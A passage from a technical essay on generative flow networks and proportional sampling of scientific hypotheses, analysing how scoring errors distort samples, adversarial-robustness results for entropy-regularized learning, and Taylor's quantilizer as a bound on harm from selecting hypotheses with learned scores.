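- The right side adds up to R(h) times the total of the backward products. Anyone who walks backward from h, picking each predecessor with the backward policy, always ends at the empty object. The probabilities of all the backward routes therefore add up to 1, and the right side is just R(h).

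So Z × P(h) = R(h), and the network draws h with probability R(h) / Z. The probabilities of all hypotheses add up to 1, so the learned value Z must equal the sum of all the scores, which was too long to compute directly.

The proof assumes that all scores are positive and that the loss is zero on every trajectory, including those that training never visits, but in practice the loss doesn't reach zero.

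Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bound the sampler's error in terms of its training loss. They measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the sampler's distribution and the correct one, which is the average log of the ratio of their probabilities. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so they add the two directions. For trajectory balance, they prove that this sum is at most twice the typical imbalance (the root mean square of the log inside the loss) times the square root of a coverage factor. The coverage factor is at least 1 and grows when training seldom visits the trajectories on which the forward and backward probabilities disagree. With a typical imbalance of 0.1 nats, the bound is 0.2 nats if the coverage factor is 1 and 2 nats if it is 100. If training never visits some of those trajectories,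 the factor is infinite and their result gives no bound.

The same paper shows that training can also stall with some imbalance left, because a network of limited flexibility may be unable to make the needed correction. Storing a separate number for every step removes this imbalance, but is practical only for small problems.

### Hypotheses that have several build orders

Only one path leads to each explanation in the fridge tree. But the arrows of a causal graph can be added in any order, so a graph with k arrows can be built in k! (k factorial) ways.

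If a program treats every order of building a hypothesis as a separate outcome with the full score, it will draw each hypothesis in proportion to its score times its number of build orders, as Bengio and colleagues proved in 2021. The arrows of a ten-arrow graph can be added in 3,628,800 orders, so the program would draw that graph about 3.6 million times as often as a one-arrow graph with the same score. This has the same effect as a scoring error of 15.1 nats in favor of the larger graph, even though both scores are correct.

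The backward policy divides a hypothesis's score among the routes that lead to it, which prevents hypotheses with several routes from being sampled too often. Suppose a fridge is so warm that two faults explain it better than either alone. A worn door seal scores 4, a broken thermostat scores 4, and the pair scores 8, so the pair should come up 50% of the time. The program can add the faults in either order and can stop after one. If each of the two routes to the pair counted for the full 8, the total would be 24 and the pair would come up 67% of the time.

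With an even backward policy, 4 of the pair's 8 litres arrive through "worn seal" and 4 through "broken thermostat". Each of these two states carries 8 litres, of which 4 stop there and 4 go on to the pair. The program starts with each fault half the time, then stops or adds the other fault with equal probability. It draws each single fault 25% of the time and the pair 50% of the time, in proportion to their scores.

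An uneven backward policy works too. If 80% of the pair's flow arrives through the worn seal, the first step goes to the seal with probability 0.65, but the final probabilities stay the same. The backward policy does affect how quickly the network learns. Whitammer and colleagues found that training on a 64-by-64 grid was much faster with a learned backward policy than with a fixed, even one. Each backward policy has exactly one matching forward policy, and some forward policies are easier for a network to represent than others.

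### Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy to earn the highest average reward. If the reward is the score, the best policy in the warm fridge example always chooses the open door, the highest-scoring hypothesis.

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are. It gives the same result as a GFlowNet when each hypothesis has only one build order, the entropy bonus has a weight of 1, and the final reward is the log of the score.

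| Policy | Average log-score | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the open door | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Each explanation a quarter of the time | 1.14 | 1.39 | 2.53 |
| In proportion to the scores | 1.59 | 1.18 | 2.77 |

The proportional policy's sum is 2.77, the log of Z, which is the highest any policy can reach. If the reward is the raw score instead of its log, the best policy draws explanations in proportion to the exponential of the score, so it picks the open door 97% of the time.

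When a hypothesis can be built in several orders, the entropy bonus causes the same overcounting as before, because it rewards spreading probability over routes. Including the backward policy in the reward corrects this. In *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, Niu, Wu and Qian (2026) give each step a reward equal to the log of its backward probability minus the log of its forward probability, and add the log-score at the end. The expected total is then log Z minus the KL divergence between the policy's distribution over trajectories and the target distribution, so it is highest when the two match.

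This equivalence weakens any safety argument that rests on GFlowNets being a different kind of system from reinforcement learning agents. The network and much of the training can be the same, and the choice of reward and the weight of the entropy bonus keep the sampler from settling on the top hypothesis. Lowering that weight from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as using an exponent (beta) of 10.

GFlowNet researchers often raise the score to a power because they want more high-scoring samples. Whitammer and colleagues used an exponent of 3 for strings of bits and for short proteins, and tried exponents from 4 to 16 for molecules. With an exponent of 16, an object with twice the score of another is sampled 65,536 times as often. A GFlowNet with that setting behaves much more like argmax than like sampling in proportion to the original score.

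### Variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo

Variational inference is a common way to approximate a posterior that statisticians can't compute. It picks a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and adjusts one of them until it is as close as possible to the posterior, usually by minimizing the KL divergence. Training a GFlowNet can be almost the same thing. Whitammer and colleagues show that if the training trajectories come from the current forward policy and the backward policy is fixed, the average trajectory balance update points in the same direction as the variational one.

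The methods differ when the trajectories come from somewhere else, such as a store of earlier samples. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) explains that the squared-log loss has the same minimum with such trajectories, as long as they cover everything the target distribution covers. A GFlowNet can therefore learn from promising hypotheses that it would rarely have sampled itself.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) needs no training. It starts from some hypothesis, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects it depending on how it would affect the score. Over a long enough run, it visits each hypothesis in proportion to its score, but that run may have to be extremely long. Suppose the data show a strong link between bad sleep and anxiety, and the current graph has an arrow from bad sleep to anxiety. A chain that can only add or delete one arrow at a time must delete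 this arrow before it can add the opposite one. If the graph without an arrow scores a million times lower, the chain accepts that deletion about once in a million attempts. Many programs add a move that reverses an arrow, which handles this case but not those that need larger rearrangements.

A GFlowNet builds every hypothesis from scratch, so it can produce the two graphs one after the other without passing through improbable ones in between. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a main reason to use the method in science, where good hypotheses may be few and far apart. A GFlowNet is called an amortized sampler because most of the computation happens during training and each later draw takes little.

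A GFlowNet still has to find the high-scoring regions during training, or generalize to them from similar ones. MCMC also has the advantage that running it longer brings its samples closer to the right distribution, whereas drawing more samples from a badly trained GFlowNet only repeats its errors.

### A test on causal graphs

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* applies the method to causal graphs. The score of a graph G is R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G). The paper uses only types of graph for which this product has an exact formula, so the score does not involve a neural network, and the experiments mainly test the sampler.

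The network starts from a graph with no arrows and adds one at a time. A filter blocks any arrow that would close a loop. The network can stop at any point, since every graph along the way is a valid hypothesis. The log-score is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct causes. Adding an arrow that points to anxiety therefore changes only the anxiety term. The training loss needs only this change in the log-score, which is quick to compute.

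With five variables, there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to list them all and calculate the exact posterior. The researchers did this for 20 random true graphs, with 100 observations from each. For every pair of variables, they compared the sampler's probabilities with the exact ones for three features: a direct arrow from one variable to the other, a path of arrows between them, and membership of one in the other's Markov blanket (the set of variables that, once known, makes the rest irrelevant to predicting it). The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly for all three features.

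This is good evidence, but matching such features is easier than matching the whole distribution. Suppose the true posterior puts 50% on a graph with two particular arrows and 50% on a graph with neither. A sampler that includes each arrow independently half the time would get both arrow probabilities right, but half of its graphs would have exactly one of the two arrows, and such graphs have zero probability under the posterior. Comparing paths would catch some such errors but not all.

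The paper also tests the methods on measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, for which biologists have a generally accepted graph, though it may be incomplete. It scores each method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a true arrow above a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On 853 measurements from a single experimental condition, the GFlowNet scored 0.541 and the six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548, so none did much better than random guessing.

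A larger dataset of 5,400 measurements includes experiments in which researchers had disturbed particular proteins.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.816 |
| GFlowNet | 0.700 |
| MCMC | 0.665 |

The GFlowNet did better than MCMC but much worse than the exact calculation, which gives the probability of each arrow but does not produce samples of whole graphs. The exact figure comes from an earlier paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap. The rest would be the sampler's error, which exists even when the score is correct.

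On simulated data, the GFlowNet was competitive with the other methods at both 20 and 50 variables, but its results varied more at 50. The researchers attribute this partly to the network not fitting the balance conditions closely.

More data also made training harder. With many observations, a single arrow can change the log-score by a huge amount, and the network has to match these changes. Rescaling the log-scores, the usual remedy, would make the network learn the wrong distribution. Dividing them all by 10, for example, would make it sample in proportion to the score raised to the power 0.1.

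### Reasoning chains in language models

Text written from left to right can be built in only one order, so the backward probabilities are all 1 and the forward policy can be an ordinary language model. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, use GFlowNet training to fine-tune such models for tasks that left-to-right writing handles poorly. For example, a language model can easily continue a story, but to fill in a missing middle it must write text that fits both what comes before and what comes after.

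Reasoning toward a known answer has the same structure. The hypothesis is a chain of reasoning that links a question to its answer. Its score is the probability of writing that chain after the question, times the probability of giving the answer after the chain. The model can calculate this score for any one chain, but summing it over all possible chains is infeasible.

Suppose the question is how many pens are left after someone buys three boxes of four and gives two away. The model writes the correct working with probability 0.2, and after that working it gives the right answer, 10, with probability 0.9. The score of the working is the product, 0.18. The model writes some incorrect working with probability 0.1, and after that working it answers 10 with probability 0.001, so the score is 0.0001. Ordinary sampling produces the incorrect working 10% of the time. A GFlowNet trained on these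 scores would almost never produce it.

The model may also write "the answer is 10" with no working. It does this with probability 0.03, and 10 then follows almost certainly, so the score is about 0.03. If these were the only three chains, a perfect proportional sampler would produce the bare statement about 14% of the time. Making the answer more probable raises a text's score whether or not the text is a valid argument, and better sampling doesn't correct that.

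Hu and colleagues (2023) report that this kind of fine-tuning can be an effective alternative to maximum-likelihood training and reward maximization.

### Scale by 2026

Since 2021, researchers have found more uses for generative flow networks. The 2026 paper by Hu, Chen and colleagues lists molecule design, combinatorial optimization, probabilistic inference, and text and image generation. But Niu and colleagues, also in 2026, tested their new training method on grids, biological sequences, molecules and causal graphs, which are much the same kinds of problem as in the early papers.

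The largest-scale evidence for the squared-log loss comes from the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models, whose developers, according to Fawkes and Hartford, used a version of it in reinforcement learning. In their version, the target changes with each round of training, because it is an exponential tilt of the previous model's distribution, as in Gans's example. If every round reached its target, ten rounds with a beta of 1 would have the same effect as one round with a beta of 10, and further rounds would push the model closer to argmax. The Kimi models therefore show that the loss works in large language models, but not that a large model can learn to sample theories in proportion to a fixed posterior.

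## What a scoring error does to a proportional sample

A sampler that draws hypotheses exactly in proportion to their learned scores still reproduces the errors in those scores. If the scores are the only source of error, we can calculate how far the sampler's distribution is from the posterior. Calculations below that have no named source are original.

### From the score to the probability

Write S(h) for the score that a hypothesis should have had and e(h) for its scoring error. The learned score is then R(h) = S(h) × exp(e(h)), and dividing by the total gives

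probability of drawing h = p(h) × exp(e(h)) / M

Here p(h) is the correct probability, and M is the average of exp(e) over all hypotheses, weighted by their correct probabilities. An error of e nats in a hypothesis's score multiplies its probability by exp(e). Dividing by M makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, so an error shared by every hypothesis cancels.

In the warm fridge example, the correct scores are 1, 3, 4 and 8. If the network overrates the blown fuse by 2 nats, the fuse's score rises from 1 to 7.4 and its probability from 6% to 33%. The open door's probability falls from 50% to 36%, although its own score is correct. Argmax still picks the door. If the error grows from 2.07 to 2.09 nats, argmax switches from always picking the door to always picking the fuse, while the sampler's probability of picking the fuse rises only from 34.6% to 35.0%.

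If no error exceeds d nats in either direction, exp(e) lies between exp(−d) and exp(d) for every hypothesis. So does M, because it is an average of these values. Each probability is therefore within a factor of exp(2d) of the correct one. This bound is 1.2 for d = 0.1, 2.7 for d = 0.5, 7.4 for d = 1 and 403 for d = 3. The worst case occurs when the network overrates a rare hypothesis by d and underrates everything else by d.

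The bound also covers groups of hypotheses and averaged forecasts. In the pump example, the correct probability of harm was 0.21, and leaving the pump off was the better choice whenever that probability exceeded 0.15. With scoring errors of up to half a nat, the averaged forecast can land anywhere from 0.11 to 0.39. Errors of up to a quarter of a nat can't push it below 0.15, so the pump still stays off. The argmax forecast was 0 before any errors, and with errors of up to half a nat it can be 0, 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which theory scores highest.

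If no error exceeds d, the hypothesis argmax picks is at most exp(2d) times less probable than the best one. Small errors therefore can't make argmax pick a hypothesis much less probable than the best one, but even a tiny error can decide which of two similarly probable hypotheses it picks, and those two can make opposite predictions.

Both guarantees are weak unless a modest d bounds the scoring error on every hypothesis. The exceptions are likely to be hypotheses unlike the scorer's training examples, where Wang and colleagues expect the worst errors. A network's score might be within half a nat of the correct value on nearly all familiar hypotheses but off by 7 nats on a few unfamiliar ones.

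### One overrated hypothesis

Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.001 for a false hypothesis and 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.149 and 0.1 for its five rivals. The network scores the rivals correctly but overrates the false hypothesis.

| Error in nats | Sampler draws the false hypothesis | Argmax picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | never |
| 3 | 2% | never |
| 5 | 13% | never |
| just over 5.7 | 23% | always |
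| 7 | 52% | always |
| 10 | 96% | always |

Argmax switches to the false hypothesis when its learned score passes 0.3, which takes an inflation of 300 times, or 5.7 nats. Smaller inflations don't change what argmax picks, so sampling does worse there. At 5 nats, it draws the false hypothesis about one time in eight. Sampling therefore accepts a small loss from moderate errors in return for a smaller loss than argmax from large ones, but by 10 nats it has little advantage left.

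How much proportional sampling helps depends on how the program uses its draws. If it sends ten hypotheses to a laboratory, a scoring error of 7 nats wastes about five of the tests, whereas testing the highest-scoring hypothesis ten times would waste all ten.

Averaging forecasts protects a decision best when a small remaining probability of harm is enough to stop the action. Suppose the false hypothesis predicts no harm and the rivals together give harm a probability of 0.21. With the pump's threshold of 0.15, the averaged forecast leads to a restart once the error reaches 6.0 nats, only slightly more than the 5.7 at which argmax starts to predict no harm. With a threshold of 0.02, which would suit a disaster, the averaged forecast doesn't lead to a restart until the error reaches 9.2 nats.

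### A million hypotheses with random errors

Suppose there are a million equally good hypotheses, each with its own random scoring error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 nat. Argmax picks the hypothesis with the largest error, which is about 4.9 nats on average.

The sampler weights each hypothesis by exp(e), where e is the error in its score. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this weighting shifts their distribution up by σ² without changing its width. With σ = 1, the sampler's draws have an average error of 1 nat, so a typical draw looks 2.7 times as good as it is, compared with about 130 times for the argmax pick.

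The hypotheses are equally good, so neither rule does worse because of which hypothesis it picks. The rules differ in the predictions they produce. Suppose a random half of the hypotheses predict that a bridge will hold, so the correct averaged answer is 50%. Argmax gives 0% or 100%. The sampler's average over all its hypotheses is typically within 0.1 percentage points of 50%, because half a million independent scoring errors on each side nearly cancel.

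Proofs from physics support this. Jana (2005), in *Exponential Random Energy Model*, studies a system of many two-way switches in which every combination of settings has an independent random energy. As long as the randomness isn't too strong, each group of combinations that share the same first few settings has the same probability as it would with no randomness. If the combinations are hypotheses and the random energies are scoring errors, this is the best case for sampling and averaging, because independent errors cancel out for any question that splits the hypotheses into large groups.

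Errors with a common cause don't cancel out in the average. If the network's scores are 2 nats too high for every hypothesis in which the bridge holds, the averaged probability that it holds rises from 50% to 88%, however many hypotheses there are.

A less obvious bias appears when the network's scores are less reliable for some hypotheses than others. In a large group of hypotheses whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the errors multiply the group's total weight by about exp(σ²/2), because an error of +3 nats adds more weight than an error of −3 nats removes. Suppose 100,000 of the million are of an unfamiliar kind, with errors that average zero but have a standard deviation of 3 nats, while the other 900,000 still have a standard deviation of 1. The unfamiliar group should get 10% of the draws but gets about 85%. Proportional sampling therefore favors the hypotheses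 that the network scores least reliably, even when it doesn't overrate them on average. Argmax favors them even more, since the largest error is around 13 nats in the unfamiliar group and under 5 in the familiar group.

### When a few errors take over

If the errors are large enough, the cancellation fails and the sampler behaves like argmax. Among N hypotheses, the number with an error near x is proportional to N × exp(−x²/(2σ²)), and an exponent of beta gives each of them a weight of exp(beta × x). The product of the two peaks at x = beta × σ², so most draws come from hypotheses with errors near that value, if any exist. But the largest of the N errors is only about σ × √(2 ln N). Once beta × σ exceeds √(2 ln N), the peak lies beyond the largest error, and the few hypotheses with the largest errors take most of the probability.

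This is the phase transition in the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981. Jana gives the threshold in physicists' units, as the square root of 2 ln 2 for 2^N combinations whose energies have a variance of N, which is exactly equivalent to the one above. *Exponential mixing time for the Davies dynamics* (2026), which concerns a quantum version of the model, summarizes the known behavior past the threshold. Nearly all the probability is on combinations whose energies are within a fixed distance of the lowest, however large the system grows. The ranked weights are random and follow the Poisson–Dirichlet law, whose parameter is the threshold divided by beta. By a standard property of that law, two independent draws give the same combination half the time when beta is twice the threshold.

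The table gives the standard deviation of the errors, in nats, at which sampling starts to concentrate. The last two rows use the numbers of causal graphs on ten and twenty variables.

| Number of equally good hypotheses | Exponent 1 | Exponent 3 | Exponent 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| 10^18 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 10^72 | 18.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |

The table's margins, which look comfortable at an exponent of 1, are too optimistic because they assume that all the hypotheses are equally good. Real posteriors usually concentrate on a small fraction of them. If 50 graphs share nearly all the probability, the threshold is about 2.8 nats, and with so few hypotheses the change is gradual.

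The errors may also grow with the amount of data, because a log-likelihood adds up one term for each observation. If a network's estimate of each term is off by a random 0.1 nats, the total error has a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats after 1,000 observations and 10 nats after 10,000. The standard deviation reaches the threshold for a million hypotheses at about 2,800 observations.

More data helps too, because the correct scores of hypotheses that make different predictions move apart in proportion to the number of observations, which is faster than random errors accumulate. But more data doesn't help with hypotheses that fit every observation equally well, such as the theories about sleep and anxiety that survey data can't tell apart. Their correct scores stay equal, while random errors push their learned scores apart. After 10,000 observations, the errors of two such theories would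 typically differ by nine or ten nats, and the sampler would favor one of them by more than 10,000 to 1 with no support from the data. The original argument for sampling was that it keeps such theories under consideration, so this kind of error deserves particular attention. An exact formula for the likelihood avoids the problem, as does a network that makes the same error for theories that make the same predictions.

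The assumption that errors are independent fails when hypotheses share parts. If a network overrates one arrow, it overrates every graph that contains that arrow. *REM universality and Poisson-Dirichlet Gibbs weights for linear random energy* (2026) finds the same transition and the same pattern of weights in a model whose energies are correlated because each is a sum of shared terms. The result holds for a random selection of exponentially many combinations of those terms. Without the selection, each term can be treated separately. If graphs could contain any set of arrows, and each arrow had its own error, an error on one arrow would change only that arrow's odds, and adding more arrows wouldn't make the sampler freeze onto a few graphs. Errors that add up over parts are therefore milder for a sampler that covers the whole space, but perhaps not for one that covers a scattered portion of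 it.

### Errors with heavy tails

Assuming normally distributed errors is optimistic, because very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution. Jana's main result concerns the double exponential distribution, in which the chance of an error beyond x falls off as exp(−x). With a scale of 1 nat, an error above 5 nats occurs about once in 300 hypotheses, compared with about once in 5,000 for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation (1.4 nats).

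Jana proves that with double exponential errors of scale 1, the transition comes at an exponent of exactly 1, whatever the number of hypotheses, which is the exponent proportional sampling uses. At a scale of 2 nats, proportional sampling is well past the transition, and about half of all pairs of draws are duplicates. Jana's formula also covers errors with tails between normal and double exponential. For a million hypotheses and an exponent of 1, the transition comes at a scale of 5.3 nats for normal errors and about 2.7 nats for a shape halfway between normal and double exponential.

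Error tails that fall off as a power of x are worse. If the chance of an error beyond x is 1/x³, the largest of a million errors is typically about 100 nats and the second largest about 79. With that 21-nat gap, the top hypothesis gets all but about a billionth of the pair's combined weight. Sampling in proportion to such a score is in practice the same as picking the highest-scoring hypothesis, and lowering the exponent to 0.5 makes no visible difference. Some limits on departure from a trusted distribution have the same weakness.

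Nobody seems to have settled which of these shapes describes the errors of networks that score scientific hypotheses. The shape matters more than the average size of the errors, and a test on typical hypotheses can't reveal it.

### A million poor hypotheses

Sampling can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose there is one good hypothesis and a million poor ones, each of which scores 10 nats lower. Each poor hypothesis is 22,000 times less likely to be drawn than the good one, but together they are 45 times more likely, so they make up about 98% of the draws.

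If the scores are correct, the good hypothesis has only a 2% chance of being true, and a program would be wrong to report it with confidence. Sampling fails when the network scores poor hypotheses too high relative to the good one. For example, each poor hypothesis might deserve a score 20 nats below the good one, but the network puts the gap at 10 because its training included too few bad hypotheses for it to learn how low to score them. The poor hypotheses should then have 0.2% of the probability in total, but the sampler returns one of them 98% of the time, while argmax still returns the good hypothesis.

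A proper prior limits the damage because its probabilities add up to 1, so a million poor hypotheses can't have more than 1 in total. If the good hypothesis has a prior of 0.001 and each poor one gives the data a log-likelihood 10 nats lower, the poor ones can take at most about 4% of the posterior. The prior in the 2025 Scientist AI plan has this effect because it halves with each extra bit of length, and telling a million hypotheses apart takes about 20 bits. Scores in drug design usually have no such prior. They rate how promising a molecule is, and there are vastly more unpromising molecules than promising ones.

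This helps explain why practitioners raise the exponent. An exponent of 2 doubles the gap from 10 nats to 20, and the sampler picks the good hypothesis 99.8% of the time. If the network had halved every log-score, an exponent of 2 would make the sampler draw from the true posterior.

But the exponent multiplies the errors along with the log-scores, and most errors aren't uniform compression.

- The bound on each probability loosens from exp(2d) to exp(2 × beta × d), measured against what correct scores would give at the same exponent. With errors of up to half a nat, the factor is 2.7 at an exponent of 1, 20 at 3, and about 9 million at 16.
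- Among the million equally good hypotheses, the average error of a draw is beta × σ². With a standard deviation of 1 nat, it goes from 1 nat to 3 at an exponent of 3. At 16, as in some of the molecule experiments, the sampler is far past the threshold and picks from the most overrated few.
- With the single overrated hypothesis from earlier, an exponent of 2 lowers its share from 13% to 9% when the error is 5 nats, and raises it from 52% to 84% when the error is 7.

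A higher exponent therefore suppresses small errors and large numbers of poor hypotheses, but increases exposure to large errors. It stops working once the largest random error among the poor hypotheses exceeds the gap. If the million poor hypotheses have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the largest error in their favor is about 14.6 nats, which is more than a gap of 10. No exponent fixes this, because even argmax picks a poor hypothesis.

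### Sampling as the best reply to an adversary

Research on reinforcement learning offers a more formal defense of sampling by showing that the right kind of random choice is the best policy when an opponent can tamper with the rewards. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a version of this for agents that act over many steps. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) covers the one-step case, which is the closest to choosing a hypothesis. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives the most general statement.

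A program chooses a distribution q over hypotheses and draws from it. Its reward is the log-score of the hypothesis it draws, and its penalty is 1/beta times the KL divergence from q to a fixed base distribution, here uniform. The q that maximizes the average reward minus the penalty is the exponential tilt from Gans's example. With a uniform base, the penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus, so beta = 1 gives proportional sampling again.

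Now let an adversary lower the log-score of each hypothesis by an amount Δ(h), which may be negative. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the penalty protects against every change that meets one condition:

the average of exp(beta × Δ) over the base distribution is at most 1

The adversary can lower the score of one hypothesis by a lot, or of many by a little, and may have to raise others to compensate. The original proof uses convex duality, but the case of a single choice has a short proof.

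1. Under q, the average of beta × Δ minus log(q/base) equals the average of log(base × exp(beta × Δ)/q).
2. The logarithm curves downward, so an average of logs never exceeds the log of the average. Here the average of base × exp(beta × Δ)/q under q is at most the sum of base × exp(beta × Δ), which the condition caps at 1. Its log is therefore at most 0.
3. So the average of Δ under q is at most 1/beta times the KL divergence, which is exactly the penalty. No permitted change can push the average reward below the penalized value.
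4. The adversary can reach that value by setting Δ = log(q/base)/beta, which meets the condition exactly. The penalized value of q is therefore its worst case.
5. The tilted distribution has the highest penalized value, so it has the best worst case.

Eysenbach and Levine take the same steps in a different order. They turn the adversary's constraint into a penalty, then use an identity to write a policy's entropy as a minimum over all possible changes to the reward.

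In the fridge example with an exponent of 1, this gives the following numbers.

| Rule | Average learned log-score | Worst average after a permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Always the open door | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| In proportion to the scores | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| Each explanation a quarter of the time | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Against argmax, the adversary uses its whole allowance to divide the open door's score by 4. Against the sampler, it does best by giving all four explanations the same true score, 4. Ortega and Lee prove that the worst case for the best policy always makes its options equally good. In a hypothesis search, proportional sampling therefore guards against the case where every difference between the learned scores is error.

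The two reinforcement learning papers disagree about what the theorem covers. Eysenbach and Levine state that a policy trained this way is not robust for the reward it was trained on. They also find, with mild surprise, that more weight on entropy shrinks the set of rewards the policy can cope with. Brekelmans and colleagues trace both results to using plain entropy instead of the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. These two quantities differ by a constant, so they lead to the same policy, but the constant changes the condition. With plain entropy, the *sum* of exp(beta × Δ) must be at most 1, instead of the average. An unchanged reward already breaks that limit, since each option contributes 1, and the adversary can only raise rewards. With the KL divergence, the unchanged reward is allowed, the adversary can lower some rewards, and a higher beta shrinks the set, as one would expect.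 The correction looks right, and it agrees with the arithmetic above. Among a million hypotheses, the most the adversary can cut from a single score is 13.8 nats at an exponent of 1 and 0.86 nats at 16.

### Whether scoring errors meet the condition

The condition applies to learned scores if Δ is the scoring error, because the correct log-score is the learned one minus the error. The theorem then requires the average of exp(beta × error) over the base distribution to be at most 1.

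Errors that average zero fail the condition unless they are all zero, because exponentiation makes a positive error raise the average by more than an equal negative error lowers it. Subtracting the same constant from every error doesn't change which hypotheses the sampler draws, so one can subtract just enough to meet the condition and reduce the guarantee by that amount. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the reduction is about beta × σ²/2. At a beta of 1, that is half a nat for a standard deviation of 1 and 4.5 nats for a standard deviation of 3. For double exponential errors with a scale of 1 or more, the reduction at the same beta grows without limit as the number of hypotheses grows.

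Gans's three outputs can test the theorem, with the learned reward as an estimate of true quality and the untuned model as the base. The reward underrates A by 0.28 and B by 0.12, and overrates the rare output C by 0.24. These errors meet the condition up to a beta of about 16. At a beta of 10, the theorem's lower bound on average quality is 0.57, and the actual average is 0.82. At 200, where the condition is far from met, the penalized value is 0.62 but the actual average is 0.555, so the bound fails.

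Meeting the condition is less reassuring when the base covers a huge space. If the overrated hypothesis from earlier is one of a million candidates and the rest have no error, an error of 7 nats raises the average to only 1.001. The scores nearly meet the condition, yet the sampler still draws a false hypothesis 52% of the time. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weak. In the example with a million poor hypotheses, it guarantees an average log-score 9.98 nats below that of the good hypothesis, while picking at random achieves 10 nats below.

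Optimality against an adversary is also easy to arrange. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any set of possible rewards, entropy-regularized training on some reward gives the best policy against the whole set. Their construction uses the log of that policy as the reward. Ortega and Lee likewise observe that one can build an objective to suit any policy. The theorem holds for every beta, with a different set of errors each time, so it can't be the reason for choosing an exponent of 1. The reason is still that correct scores then give correct probabilities.

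The experiments don't settle the matter either. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks and evaluated them on the worst reward in the set, and only the entropy-regularized agents did well. But the worst reward is the ordinary reward minus the log of the policy's probabilities, which is what those agents had trained to maximize. The result confirms the mathematics but doesn't test the kinds of error a learned reward makes.

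Checking whether a real scorer meets the condition requires estimating an average that rare, large errors dominate. A single error of 13.8 nats among a million hypotheses doubles that average, and an audit of a thousand hypotheses chosen at random would miss that error 99.9% of the time.

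## Quantilization and other limits measured from a trusted distribution

An audit that draws hypotheses at random will usually miss the few that a network has badly overrated, but their rarity can also help. If bad hypotheses almost never come up in draws from a trusted distribution, called the base distribution, then a selection rule that stays close to it will rarely draw them either, even if nobody knows which ones they are. Selection rules differ in how far they can move away from the base distribution.

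### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It draws at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines it exactly. Applied to hypotheses, the procedure is:

1. Rank the hypotheses by learned score, highest first.
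2. Go down the list, adding up their base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. Draw each hypothesis that fits completely with its base probability divided by q. The hypothesis at which the total reaches q gets whatever probability is left.
4. Never draw the others.

Suppose a repair firm's records supply a base distribution for the warm fridge, and q is 0.25.

| Explanation | Learned score | Base probability | Quantilizer |
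|---|---|---|---|
| Door left open | 8 | 10% | 40% |
| Broken thermostat | 4 | 30% | 60% |
| Loose plug | 3 | 20% | 0% |
| Blown fuse | 1 | 40% | 0% |

The door's entire 10% fits within the top 25%, so its probability is 0.10/0.25 = 40%. Only half of the thermostat's 30% fits, so its probability is 60%. The quantilizer therefore picks the thermostat more often than the door, although the thermostat's score is half as high. A quantilizer uses scores only for ranking, so raising the door's score from 8 to 8 million would not change these probabilities, whereas a proportional sampler would then pick the door almost every time.

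At q = 1, the quantilizer draws from the base distribution. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches argmax over the hypotheses the base distribution can produce.

### The bound and its proof

Write D(h) for the base probability of a hypothesis, Q(h) for the quantilizer's probability, and c(h) for the expected cost of acting on it, which can't be negative. A hypothesis that fits completely comes up exactly 1/q times as often as in the base distribution. The one at the boundary comes up at most 1/q times as often, and the rest never come up. So Q(h) ≤ D(h)/q for every hypothesis, and

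average cost under the quantilizer = sum of Q(h) × c(h) ≤ sum of D(h) × c(h) / q = average cost under the base / q

Suppose acting on a draw from the base distribution causes an accident with probability 0.0001, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer then causes an accident with probability at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. The probability reaches this limit if every accident-causing hypothesis ranks in the top 1%. If the score were unrelated to accidents, the probability would stay at 0.0001 on average.

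MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the limit as 10 times the base cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Demski and Garrabrant use the same calculation to choose q from the average cost someone can tolerate. If that is 0.001 and the base cost is 0.0001, q can be set to 0.1.

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the scoring errors. They can have heavy tails, share a common cause, or be chosen by an adversary who can't change the base distribution.

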